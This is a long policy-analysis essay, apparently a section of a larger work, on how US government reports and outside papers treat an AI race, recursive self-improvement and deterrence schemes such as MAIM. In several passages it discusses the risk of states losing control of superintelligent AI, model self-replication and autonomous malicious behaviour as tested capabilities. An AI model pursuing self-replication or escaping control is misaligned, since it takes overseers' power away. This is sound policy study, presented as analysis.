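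The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with industry experts that AI as capable as a person was at least decades away. It also argued that the government's near-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and funding research on longer-term problems.

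This is a reasonable answer to the worry about control, since research on making today's software reliable might also help with a much more powerful system. But it addresses steps 4 and 5 poorly, because if a short lead could decide which country dominates the others, the government would have to think about secrecy, spies and treaties, which have little to do with making a driverless car safe.

Most of the committee's 23 recommendations concerned research funding, training, fairness and the regulation of products such as cars and drones. In two that came closer to the subject, the committee wanted officials to watch for milestones in AI and to monitor the state of AI in other countries. President Obama said something similar in an interview with *Wired*, which Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). He thought general AI was still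 "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, but he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was coming.

Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that the committee had compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public. He had no evidence for that, but his suspicion is a useful reminder that all these documents record only the reasons officials were willing to publish.

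The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), quoted a White House report's conclusion that AI systems should be governable, open and understandable, and should work well with people. US officials were then far from treating AI as a race.

### Nuclear weapons, aircraft, cyber and biotechnology

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made a much stronger case for AI's importance, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. The study came from Harvard's Belfer Center, not the government, but they wrote it for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

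Allen and Chan examined how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technologies, and compared them by destructiveness, cost, technical difficulty, civilian use and how easily a rival could monitor them. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, but they are expensive, and governments can look for the factories that make them. Cyber weapons are cheap, and the skills and computers needed to make them have many civilian uses. Allen and Chan thought AI combined great destructive potential with much of what makes cyber weapons hard to control. They concluded that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but governments can manage them.

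They recommended war games on AI, more money for basic research, organisations dedicated to AI safety, and a study of which military uses the United States should try to restrict by treaty. Their case does not depend on self-improvement, since they thought that even if all basic research on AI stopped, engineers would still have five or ten years of work applying existing knowledge. None of their four comparisons involves a technology that designs a better version of itself, as the recursion argument requires. A nuclear bomb, for example, does not design a better bomb. The comparisons are therefore good evidence about how governments handle powerful weapons, but we cannot use them to judge whether the first country to develop AI would keep widening its lead over the rest.

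Jason Matheny, the IARPA director who asked for the study, had earlier worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He later served on the National Security Commission on AI, then in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND. At least one senior official therefore knew the recursion argument almost firsthand, but this does not show that he used it in government, and the documents written around him gave other reasons.

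### Two generations ahead

In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, published in March 2021, opens by warning that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it as the leading AI power within a decade.

The commissioners argued that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field. AI technologies would therefore be "a source of enormous power for the companies and countries that harness them." The winner in this account is the country that uses AI across its armed forces, intelligence agencies and economy, even if another country invented the technology.

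They therefore recommended that the armed forces and intelligence agencies be ready for AI by 2025, that civilian research funding double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. The report's urgency comes from how widely useful AI is and how determined China was to lead, and neither point requires AI systems to do AI research. Schmidt addressed that possibility four years later in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote.

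### As large a lead as possible

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had set up to continue his commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that this no longer suited the strategic environment. For technologies such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

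Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department began requiring companies to have a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and restricted the tools for making advanced chips. The department explained that China used such chips to develop advanced weapons, to make military decisions and logistics faster and more accurate, and to monitor its own citizens. Its examples included radar, electronic warfare and signals intelligence.

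Sullivan's stated reason for wanting a lead in chips was that they are "foundational", meaning that many other technologies depend on them. A lead in chips therefore helps with weapons, medicine and codebreaking all at once. In this argument, one advance leads to others in different fields, but those advances do not feed back into AI research. His phrase would also fit the recursion argument, because if AI research will one day speed itself up, each extra month of lead could matter a great deal when that happens, and it makes sense to want as many months as possible.

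Enforcement of the controls also suggests broader aims, though the evidence is weak. Chinese companies can train models on chips they rent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes how the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek, which the United States had blacklisted in 2019, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. Two years after the controls began, the government still had no comprehensive power to restrict such rentals. Officials who were mainly worried about an intelligence explosion in China would have had a strong reason to close that gap first, but they may have lacked the legal authority.

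In January 2025, Amodei, who was outside the government, used the recursion argument to defend the existing chip controls, saying that AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. The policy's makers had not published that reason in 2022.

### "Automate development"

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the first such order on the subject. It is the most important of these documents for the argument about self-improving AI because it gave agencies instructions and covers AI that builds AI.

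The government's AI Safety Institute was to test whether the most advanced models could help with hacking, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on their own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The last item is the one relevant to self-improving AI. The institute had 180 days to begin pre-release tests of at least two models, if the companies agreed.

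A year earlier, Biden's executive order on AI had asked companies to report on the possibility of "self-replication or propagation", in which a model copies itself to other computers. Copying does not improve a model, and automating the development of other models comes much closer to step 1. But the words "with such capabilities" limit the phrase to models that are dangerous in one of the other ways on the list. Officials seem to have been worried about an AI that produced more models skilled in hacking or weapons. They did not ask how much faster a laboratory would improve its models if AI did the research, or how far ahead it would get.

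The phrase appears in the part of the memorandum about safety, where Biden's officials identified automated AI development as a risk to test for. The part about keeping America's lead covers visas for foreign researchers, power supplies for data centres, and the design of better chips, but it doesn't mention AI-driven research as a way to pull ahead.

Other passages do not go further, though some might seem to. The memorandum attributes recent progress partly to "compounding algorithmic improvements", but improvements compound whenever each one builds on the last, even if people make all of them. It also says that American security agencies developed radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion to gain a "decisive edge". Bostrom also used the word "decisive", but he meant an advantage large enough to take over the world, which radar did not give anyone. The memorandum warns only that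 the United States might lose ground to its competitors. Lael Brainard, the president's economic adviser, used similar language in her *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), calling leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security in the coming years.

The order on protecting secrets is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument. It directs officials to guard "critical technical artifacts", which would make it much cheaper for a rival to recreate a powerful AI system. Like Aschenbrenner, the government worried that a rival might catch up by stealing. But stolen technology is worth having whether or not it can improve itself, so the order does not show that officials shared his reasons.

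Sullivan presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University. He said that America could have the best team and still lose by not putting it on the field. He feared that American laboratories would build the best models while China was quicker to put models to use. In Aschenbrenner's account, by contrast, the leading models would themselves widen the lead, so a slow start in using them would matter less.

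The institute did look at automated AI development. In November 2024 it published the results of tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests, run jointly with its British counterpart, covered software and AI development among other subjects. The same day, Congress received a much more dramatic proposal.

### One recommendation, two bullet points

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress but has no power to carry out its own recommendations. Leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. On 19 November 2024 it recommended that Congress set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. According to The Washington Times (2024), this was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report.

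The Commission defined AGI as a system that would at least equal people in every kind of thinking, and also as one that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are very different standards. A system that only matched people at everything would meet the first, and most writers would call it AGI. The second describes superintelligence and is close to Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The country could reach the first and still be years from the second, or only months away if the recursion argument is right. The Commission did not say which one it wanted the country to race for.

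The definition also makes step 1 true without anyone having to mention it. AI research is a task, so a system that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task surpasses them at AI research. Good took the next step in his following sentence and asked what such a machine would design. The Commission instead turned to procurement. It suggested two actions:

- Congress should give the government broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the money to pay for them.
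- The secretary of defense should give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules that let the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders.

Neither action addresses how to control the system or keep its designs secret. Aschenbrenner, who proposed a government project similar to the Commission's, had devoted a chapter to each problem.

In the chapter that contains the recommendation, the Commission argued that the country with a lead in key technologies, especially those that favour whoever moves first, would tip the balance of power. It applied this general argument to AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. It discussed chips, cloud computing and language models at length, with figures for Chinese chip subsidies and the number of data centres abroad, but did not return to AGI or explain why the first country to get it could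 keep the others from following.

That account includes some reasons to doubt that a crash programme was necessary. The Commission cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in producing the most advanced processors in volume. Industry insiders thought China's generative AI was at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba had put the gap at two years. But some analysts thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models had nearly caught up with GPT-4 by some measures. The Chinese government plans the account described aimed to make China a leader in AI by 2030 and to spread digital technology through its economy, neither of which requires trying to build a machine smarter than any human.

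The chapter attributes the shock to China's AI industry in late 2022 to "ChatGPT-3", a model that never existed. The product was ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5. The mistake is trivial in itself but odd in a document that calls for a national effort to build ChatGPT's successor, and it suggests that nobody with a close knowledge of the field checked every line.

Commissioners gave more of their reasoning to the press. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, quoted Jacob Helberg, who pointed out that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. That is true of steamships and factories. It is a reason to move early, but countries have done so in many ways without a Manhattan Project. Martina and Tong also noted that the Commission gave no specific investment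 strategies.

The Commission therefore recommended the same policy as Aschenbrenner without giving his argument for it, though some commissioners may have had that argument in mind. The omission matters because the case for a crash programme to build AGI, rather than ordinary support for a promising industry, is weak unless the first country to succeed gains something that the second does not.

### The Manhattan Trap

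A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for a race to superintelligence requires two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman did not defend either assumption, but they argued that anyone who accepts both should oppose the race.

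They first argued that a decisive advantage would require extremely fast improvement and a system that could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. If AI improved gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. One way to get such fast improvement, they wrote, is a feedback loop created by automated AI research. The race therefore makes sense only if something like the recursion argument is right.

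If this argument is right, other countries have good reason to panic. If China expected the United States to gain the power to disarm it, it could attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. China would not want a nuclear war, but it might hope that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

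They considered three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its project, but the electricity, chips and researchers it would need would make that hard. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning and so prefer to keep racing, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

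Spying does not solve the problem, because the American project helps China keep up if Chinese spies succeed, and China has more reason to attack if they fail.

The second danger is that the state loses control of the system it has built. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is in general. They argued that a system able to defeat the world's armies would be a catastrophe if nobody controlled it, and that the rapid improvement needed to build one would leave little time to work out how to control it. A control method that worked on one version might fail a few weeks later on a version a hundred times more capable.

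Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman thought this undercut the claim that America has to win to protect democracy.

### How much trust is enough

Advocates of racing can accept all these dangers and still say that a country has no choice. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which would be just as bad for America. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10% risk.

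The example leaves out the danger of war. If building superintelligence also brings a 15% chance of a disastrous attack, the total risk of racing is about 23.5%, and holding back becomes the better choice. The United States could also try to lower the 20%. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back would be safer even without any danger of war.

Katzke and Futerman therefore saw the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it believed its rival would too. This table shows what one state receives in their example.

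| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

A side does slightly better by racing if its rival races, but it loses most of the benefit if it races while the rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

We can use the table to calculate how much a state needs to trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so on these numbers a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

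The result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing while the rival holds back. Somebody who thinks America could control superintelligence, and would use it well, might put this value at 9, and then *p* has to be more than 50%. Above 10, winning alone is better than both sides holding back, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman wrote that their analysis works even if states prefer mutual restraint only slightly. This is true of the type of game, but a state with only a slight preference needs far more confidence in its rival, and inspectors would find that much harder to provide.

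### A lead worth having but not worth a war

The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is to reject its all-or-nothing premise. An official could believe that building AGI first would bring a large military and economic advantage, but not the power to disarm a nuclear state. In that case, America would have a reason to want the lead, and China would have a reason to compete but not to risk a war. Losing control of a system that could not defeat the world's armies would also be less catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman partly allow for this, since they chose superintelligence as the clearest case and accepted that AGI might help a state mainly by spreading through its economy.

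Some history supports this reply. The Commission's chapter mentions Project 596, the programme that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. American officials had considered attacking it and decided not to, although China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. More recently, the United States announced that it wanted as large a lead as possible in chips and cut off China's supply, and China responded with subsidies and trade restrictions. States often tolerate a rival's progress in weapons they fear. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

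These cases show that a state may tolerate a serious loss of advantage. They are weaker evidence that it would tolerate a threat to its survival. China may have responded calmly to the chip controls because its leaders did not believe that superintelligence was near.

The reply also makes a Manhattan Project much less urgent, because coming second is bearable if the advantage is large but not decisive. Ordinary measures such as research funding, chip controls and faster adoption, which the earlier documents recommended, may then be enough. An advocate of the Commission's programme has to argue that the advantage would be big enough to justify a crash effort but too small to provoke an attack. Such an advantage may exist, but the Commission did not describe it.

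Another weakness in *The Manhattan Trap* has become clearer since 2024. Katzke and Futerman were hopeful about inspections partly because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. But the companies now automating their own research use much the same models and data centres to serve ordinary customers. An inspector could see that a data centre was busy but might struggle to tell whether it was doing research or serving customers.

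Others have since extended the case against racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, more likely to turn into a war. Such a war could start without anyone deciding to attack a data centre. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Katzke and Futerman did, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

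### Manhattan without AGI

The Commission's proposal appealed to both parties' wish to outcompete China. Axios (2025) reported in February that this wish was widespread in Washington, and that neither Congress nor the new Trump administration meant to regulate AI companies much. But the administration's own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, returned to the simpler argument that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It called for faster adoption, more data centres and exports of American AI to allies. In that argument, a country wins by having the most customers and computers, and a rival that falls behind can still catch up.

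The comparison with the Manhattan Project reappeared in November 2025, but for a different goal. President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department was to use its supercomputers and scientific data to build AI systems that could test hypotheses and automate parts of research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. The aim was to speed up science rather than to improve AI itself.

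Congress was more cautious than its commission. In its December 2025 defence act, it told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where advanced AI was heading, including the possibility of AGI. The White House did not use the word "superintelligence" until September 2026, in an accord with AI companies about controls on their work.

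## Superintelligence Strategy and automated research as a trigger

Katzke and Futerman warned in December 2024 that a rival might attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished. Three months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using that danger as a deterrent. They argued that no major power would make a bid for AI dominance if it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

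Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, whose commission had wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. Schmidt now argued that trying to get too far ahead in AI would be dangerous, even for the country in the lead.

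### A population of researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Turing's 1951 remark and Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, then replace the single AI that edits itself with a population of AIs that designs the next generation. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people.

Drexler and others had already described AI research as the work of many systems. This view is especially useful for deterrence because many automated researchers need many chips. Rivals can see a data centre that cost billions of dollars, but they could hardly find or stop a program rewriting itself on one computer.

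"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of a developer that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and copies it 10,000 times, which is nominally equivalent to a million human researchers. But its argument assumes only a tenfold speed-up, the figure used in the six-month example.

This is a large discount. If the laboratory started with 1,000 human researchers, its research effort has grown a thousandfold, enough for the 63-fold initial speed-up calculated earlier with λ at 0.6. A speed-up of only tenfold implies a λ of about a third, which means each doubling of effort raises the pace by 26%. The discount allows for a lot of duplicated work and for researchers waiting for chips.

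*Superintelligence Strategy* also doesn't depend on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Its example would work even if a tenfold pace faded after a year, though it still assumes the pace would last that long. The paper acknowledges that rivals would have months to notice and respond at that pace. This helps the case for deterrence but makes it less certain that the leader would gain overwhelming power.

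### Threatened either way

If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" on power, which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument this way and concludes that rivals have a motive to stop the project in either case.

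Aschenbrenner's case for racing depended mostly on the first danger, and Yudkowsky worried mostly about the second. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines them, which makes it much harder for the leader to reassure anyone. Better methods of control would reduce the risk of an accident but make a monopoly more likely, and a promise to share the benefits would not reduce the risk of an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the leader's allies would have reason to worry, since an AI that nobody controlled would threaten them too.

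Both cases assume that somebody succeeds in building superintelligence. But the project might stall, or produce a very useful system that gives nobody a monopoly, and a rival that attacked it would then have risked a war for little. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. That is a good reason to watch a rival's laboratories and make plans, but a weaker reason to attack them, because an attack risks war whether or not the companies are right.

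Recursion is tempting despite the danger of losing control, because it may be the fastest route to the monopoly. A government that fears losing to a rival might accept a risk it would otherwise refuse, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state deters a rival by threatening to disable its AI project before it is finished, rather than by threatening retaliation.

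Critics argued that MAIM lacks many of the conditions that made MAD work. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, including a clear red line, a visible attack and a known attacker. A nuclear launch meets these three, but they thought AI development met none of them. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that some of the differences from MAD do not matter, because a state that disables a project early does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can later prove who did it.

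MAIM has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Both rely on acting early, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Iranian case therefore offers little evidence of what would happen if China or the United States tried to disable the other's most valuable laboratories.

Wildeford and Delaney also complained that the paper does not make clear whether it is predicting this stand-off or recommending it. A commenter defending the paper under their article admitted that it could have been clearer, but said it does both. According to the commenter, it predicts that states will be able to watch and disrupt each other's AI projects, because these depend on huge concentrations of computers. It also recommends that states preserve this ability, even if technology later makes the projects easier to hide or protect.

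To keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments agree on a ladder of responses, from mild to severe, so that a government could back down before a crisis became a war. They should also put data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted laboratories guarded like military bases.

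But Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article published the same week, they proposed tracking AI chips rather like uranium. A laboratory would thus have to keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to a rival government. Some level of security may do this, since governments have far greater resources than criminals, but it would be hard to maintain as criminals got better tools.

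"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects the Manhattan Project for AI that the congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. Such a project would be easy to see and open to attack, and Hendrycks and his colleagues thought its supporters assumed that China would do nothing to avoid being dominated or endangered. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar objection, but they proposed agreements as the solution. Hendrycks and his colleagues doubted that states would keep to a moratorium without a threat to enforce it.

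Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI that its members would be willing to enforce with military force. MAIM starts with threats instead of a treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that rivals who can already disrupt each other's projects will come to prefer inspections and formal agreements.

MAIM leaves room for countries to keep competing. The TIME article also calls for tighter controls on chip exports and more American chip manufacturing. The United States would try to stay ahead in AI without seeking a monopoly, and China would have to be able to tell the difference. Recursion would not stay off limits forever, since "Superintelligence Strategy" ends by looking ahead to a slow version under human supervision.

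### An activity instead of a label

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, treats recursion mainly as a danger and a temptation. Its appendix includes fully autonomous AI research in a short list of critical capabilities, alongside sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. The paper expects states to work out their own red lines, the thresholds at which they would respond. The TIME article came closer to naming one, suggesting that the United States might threaten sabotage if a rival were on the "cusp of recursively-improving superintelligence."

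Critics soon asked exactly where the line was. By April, Hendrycks had written on X that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research were "an example red line", a post David Abecassis quotes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing recursion as "a specific activity worth deterring", and wrote that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without people.

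*Superintelligence Strategy* makes an activity, automated research, the trigger because a state making a threat has to tell its rival what to avoid. The paper calls "AGI" a vacuous threshold. As the commission's double definition showed, two governments could use the word in the same treaty and mean systems years apart. A laboratory could also cross the threshold by accident, or find out only months later that it had, whereas it would have to decide to run thousands of automated researchers. Running them also widens the gap between rivals, which a very capable chatbot that everyone can rent might not do.

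The boundaries of automated research are also unclear. MIRI warned of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude leads suggest how this might look inside a laboratory. The share rose sharply over six months in 2026, but no single day in that period would have been an obvious trigger.

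The word "fully" causes another problem, because a state could gain most of the dangerous lead without crossing the line as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Suppose people keep doing 5% of the research at their old speed, and AI does the other 95% nineteen times faster. The research as a whole then runs ten times faster, which is the speed-up the paper warns about, but it is not fully autonomous. A line based on speed would avoid this problem, but speed is much harder to observe than whether people are still doing research.

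Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still affect how people behave. If a state crossed an unclear line, it would learn this from a mild early response.

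Ambiguity works best when the two sides have had time to learn each other's habits. The United States and Russia have decades of experience in judging what the other will tolerate from a ship or an aircraft, but none with automated laboratories. A mild response is useful as a message only if the other side recognises it as one.

### Whether anyone could get far enough ahead

Besides the small gap between American and Chinese AI, Wildeford and Delaney gave two other reasons to doubt that the leader would gain enough power to justify any of this. China could probably steal a leading model, and both countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

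The commenter defending the paper largely accepted the reasoning. If both sides were confident the gap would stay small, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. But a short lead in time could become a large lead in capability once research sped up, as in the six-month example at the start. The commenter also suggested that theft is a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap.

Theft may narrow the gap less than that implies. Delaney later pointed out that China might not have enough chips to compete, even if it had the same models. Suppose it stole the leader's automated researchers but could run only a fifth as many. With λ at 0.6, its research would progress at about 38% of the leader's pace, so the gap would start growing again immediately after the theft.

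The doubt about nuclear weapons is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole access to superintelligence "might" undermine nuclear deterrence, but they give no more evidence for this than Aschenbrenner did. They don't quite need to prove it, because MAIM depends on what rivals fear. But a government that trusted its nuclear weapons to survive would have much less reason to start a dangerous confrontation over a data centre.

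### Too fast, or too slow

MIRI objected that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. It argued that a state that waited until automated researchers were running would be acting at about the last possible moment, and that the same AI that writes ordinary software today might soon afterwards design a weapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They thought the same inspections could support an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster.

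Speed affects both the time available to respond and the reason to respond. In this table, the leader automates its research when it is six months ahead, and the rival continues at the old pace. The gap between them is given in months or years of ordinary progress.

| Speed-up | Gap after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 33 months | 5 years |
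| 100 times | 9 years | 25 years | 50 years |

If research runs at three times the old pace, the rival has plenty of time to act but may decide that an eighteen-month gap is not worth a war. At a hundred times the old pace, the rival falls nine years behind before its intelligence agencies have finished their first report. MAIM fits best between these speeds, when the gap grows fast enough to frighten a government but still leaves it time to respond.

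Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the same trade-off. He thinks takeoff will probably last months to years, which would give China time to notice. But he says influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models can lead to superintelligence, so even with more time, China might see what American laboratories were doing and not think it dangerous.

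MIRI proposes moving the line back to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. These activities would be much easier to see and would give more warning. But the earlier line would also forbid a great deal of ordinary AI, a result that *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to avoid by singling out recursion.

### What a state loses by stopping

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that even a believable threat to attack a state's AI programme might not persuade it to stop. A state that gives in loses its programme anyway, whereas one that ignores the threat loses it only if the attack comes. On this reasoning, the state has nothing to gain by stopping.

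The objection is correct if the threat covers all advanced AI, but much weaker if the threat covers only recursive self-improvement. A state could then stop the forbidden research and keep its data centres, its customers and its ordinary AI industry. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, keeping that industry at 20, and losing everything in an attack at 0. It should stop if it thinks the attack has more than an 80% chance of success. If it also thinks that winning carries a 50% chance of losing control, and values that outcome at 0, the threshold falls to 60%. If stopping means giving up the industry too, the state has no reason to stop unless the attack is certain to succeed.

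Making an activity the red line clarifies the threat and also leaves the other side something to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this point when they say that tying threats to especially risky methods would push a determined rival towards safer ones. They also reply that a rival that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research.

Even 60% is a demanding figure, and MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Abecassis reports that in the war games he had seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly. A delay might be enough if it affected only the leading side, since losing six months would erase a six-month lead, but the lead would not change if both sides lost six months.

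If delay is not enough, a state might threaten to harm its rival in ways unrelated to AI. MIRI considers such punishment more likely to escalate than an attempt to block one project. Wildeford and Delaney think even limited sabotage might be too dangerous to threaten, because the target could threaten to retaliate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

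Hendrycks and Khoja use this kind of warning to show that vague red lines can deter. If such warnings have helped protect the American power grid, they might also protect American data centres by making China hesitate to carry out the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Their example therefore supports deterrence in general but counts against MAIM.

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. Their argument is persuasive when the bid is real, but a company may automate its research just to sell a better product, and its government may not have planned anything.

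Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people at present would regard training an AI as normal business and an attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities by the time they accepted MAD. MAIM would require them to accept new rules before anyone had built a superintelligence.

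### What rivals can see

Deterrence depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will often misjudge this. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much and leaves little visible evidence. DeepSeek surprised many American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected.

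Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that put China far ahead. Each side will accept more false alarms as it grows more afraid of missing an advance by the other.

False alarms could outnumber real detections even if spies were right about 95% of projects. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are secretly running a recursion. If spies detect 18 of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, or 49 projects, nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. These mistakes would do less harm if states began with questions and mild pressure and had time to escalate slowly.

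A spy who can tell whether a laboratory has automated its research can probably also steal its methods, so the laboratory has good reason to keep spies out. States might also spread false information to appear further behind than they are. Arnold thinks fear of being attacked first could then push each side to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other anyway. But under MAIM they would also prepare to act on what they find, which makes a mistaken report more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that MAIM would encourage inspections, which could reduce the mistakes.

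MIRI sees this as circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it can't be sure when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That might work if the early years were calm, but espionage would be least reliable when trust between the two sides was lowest.

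### One chance in four

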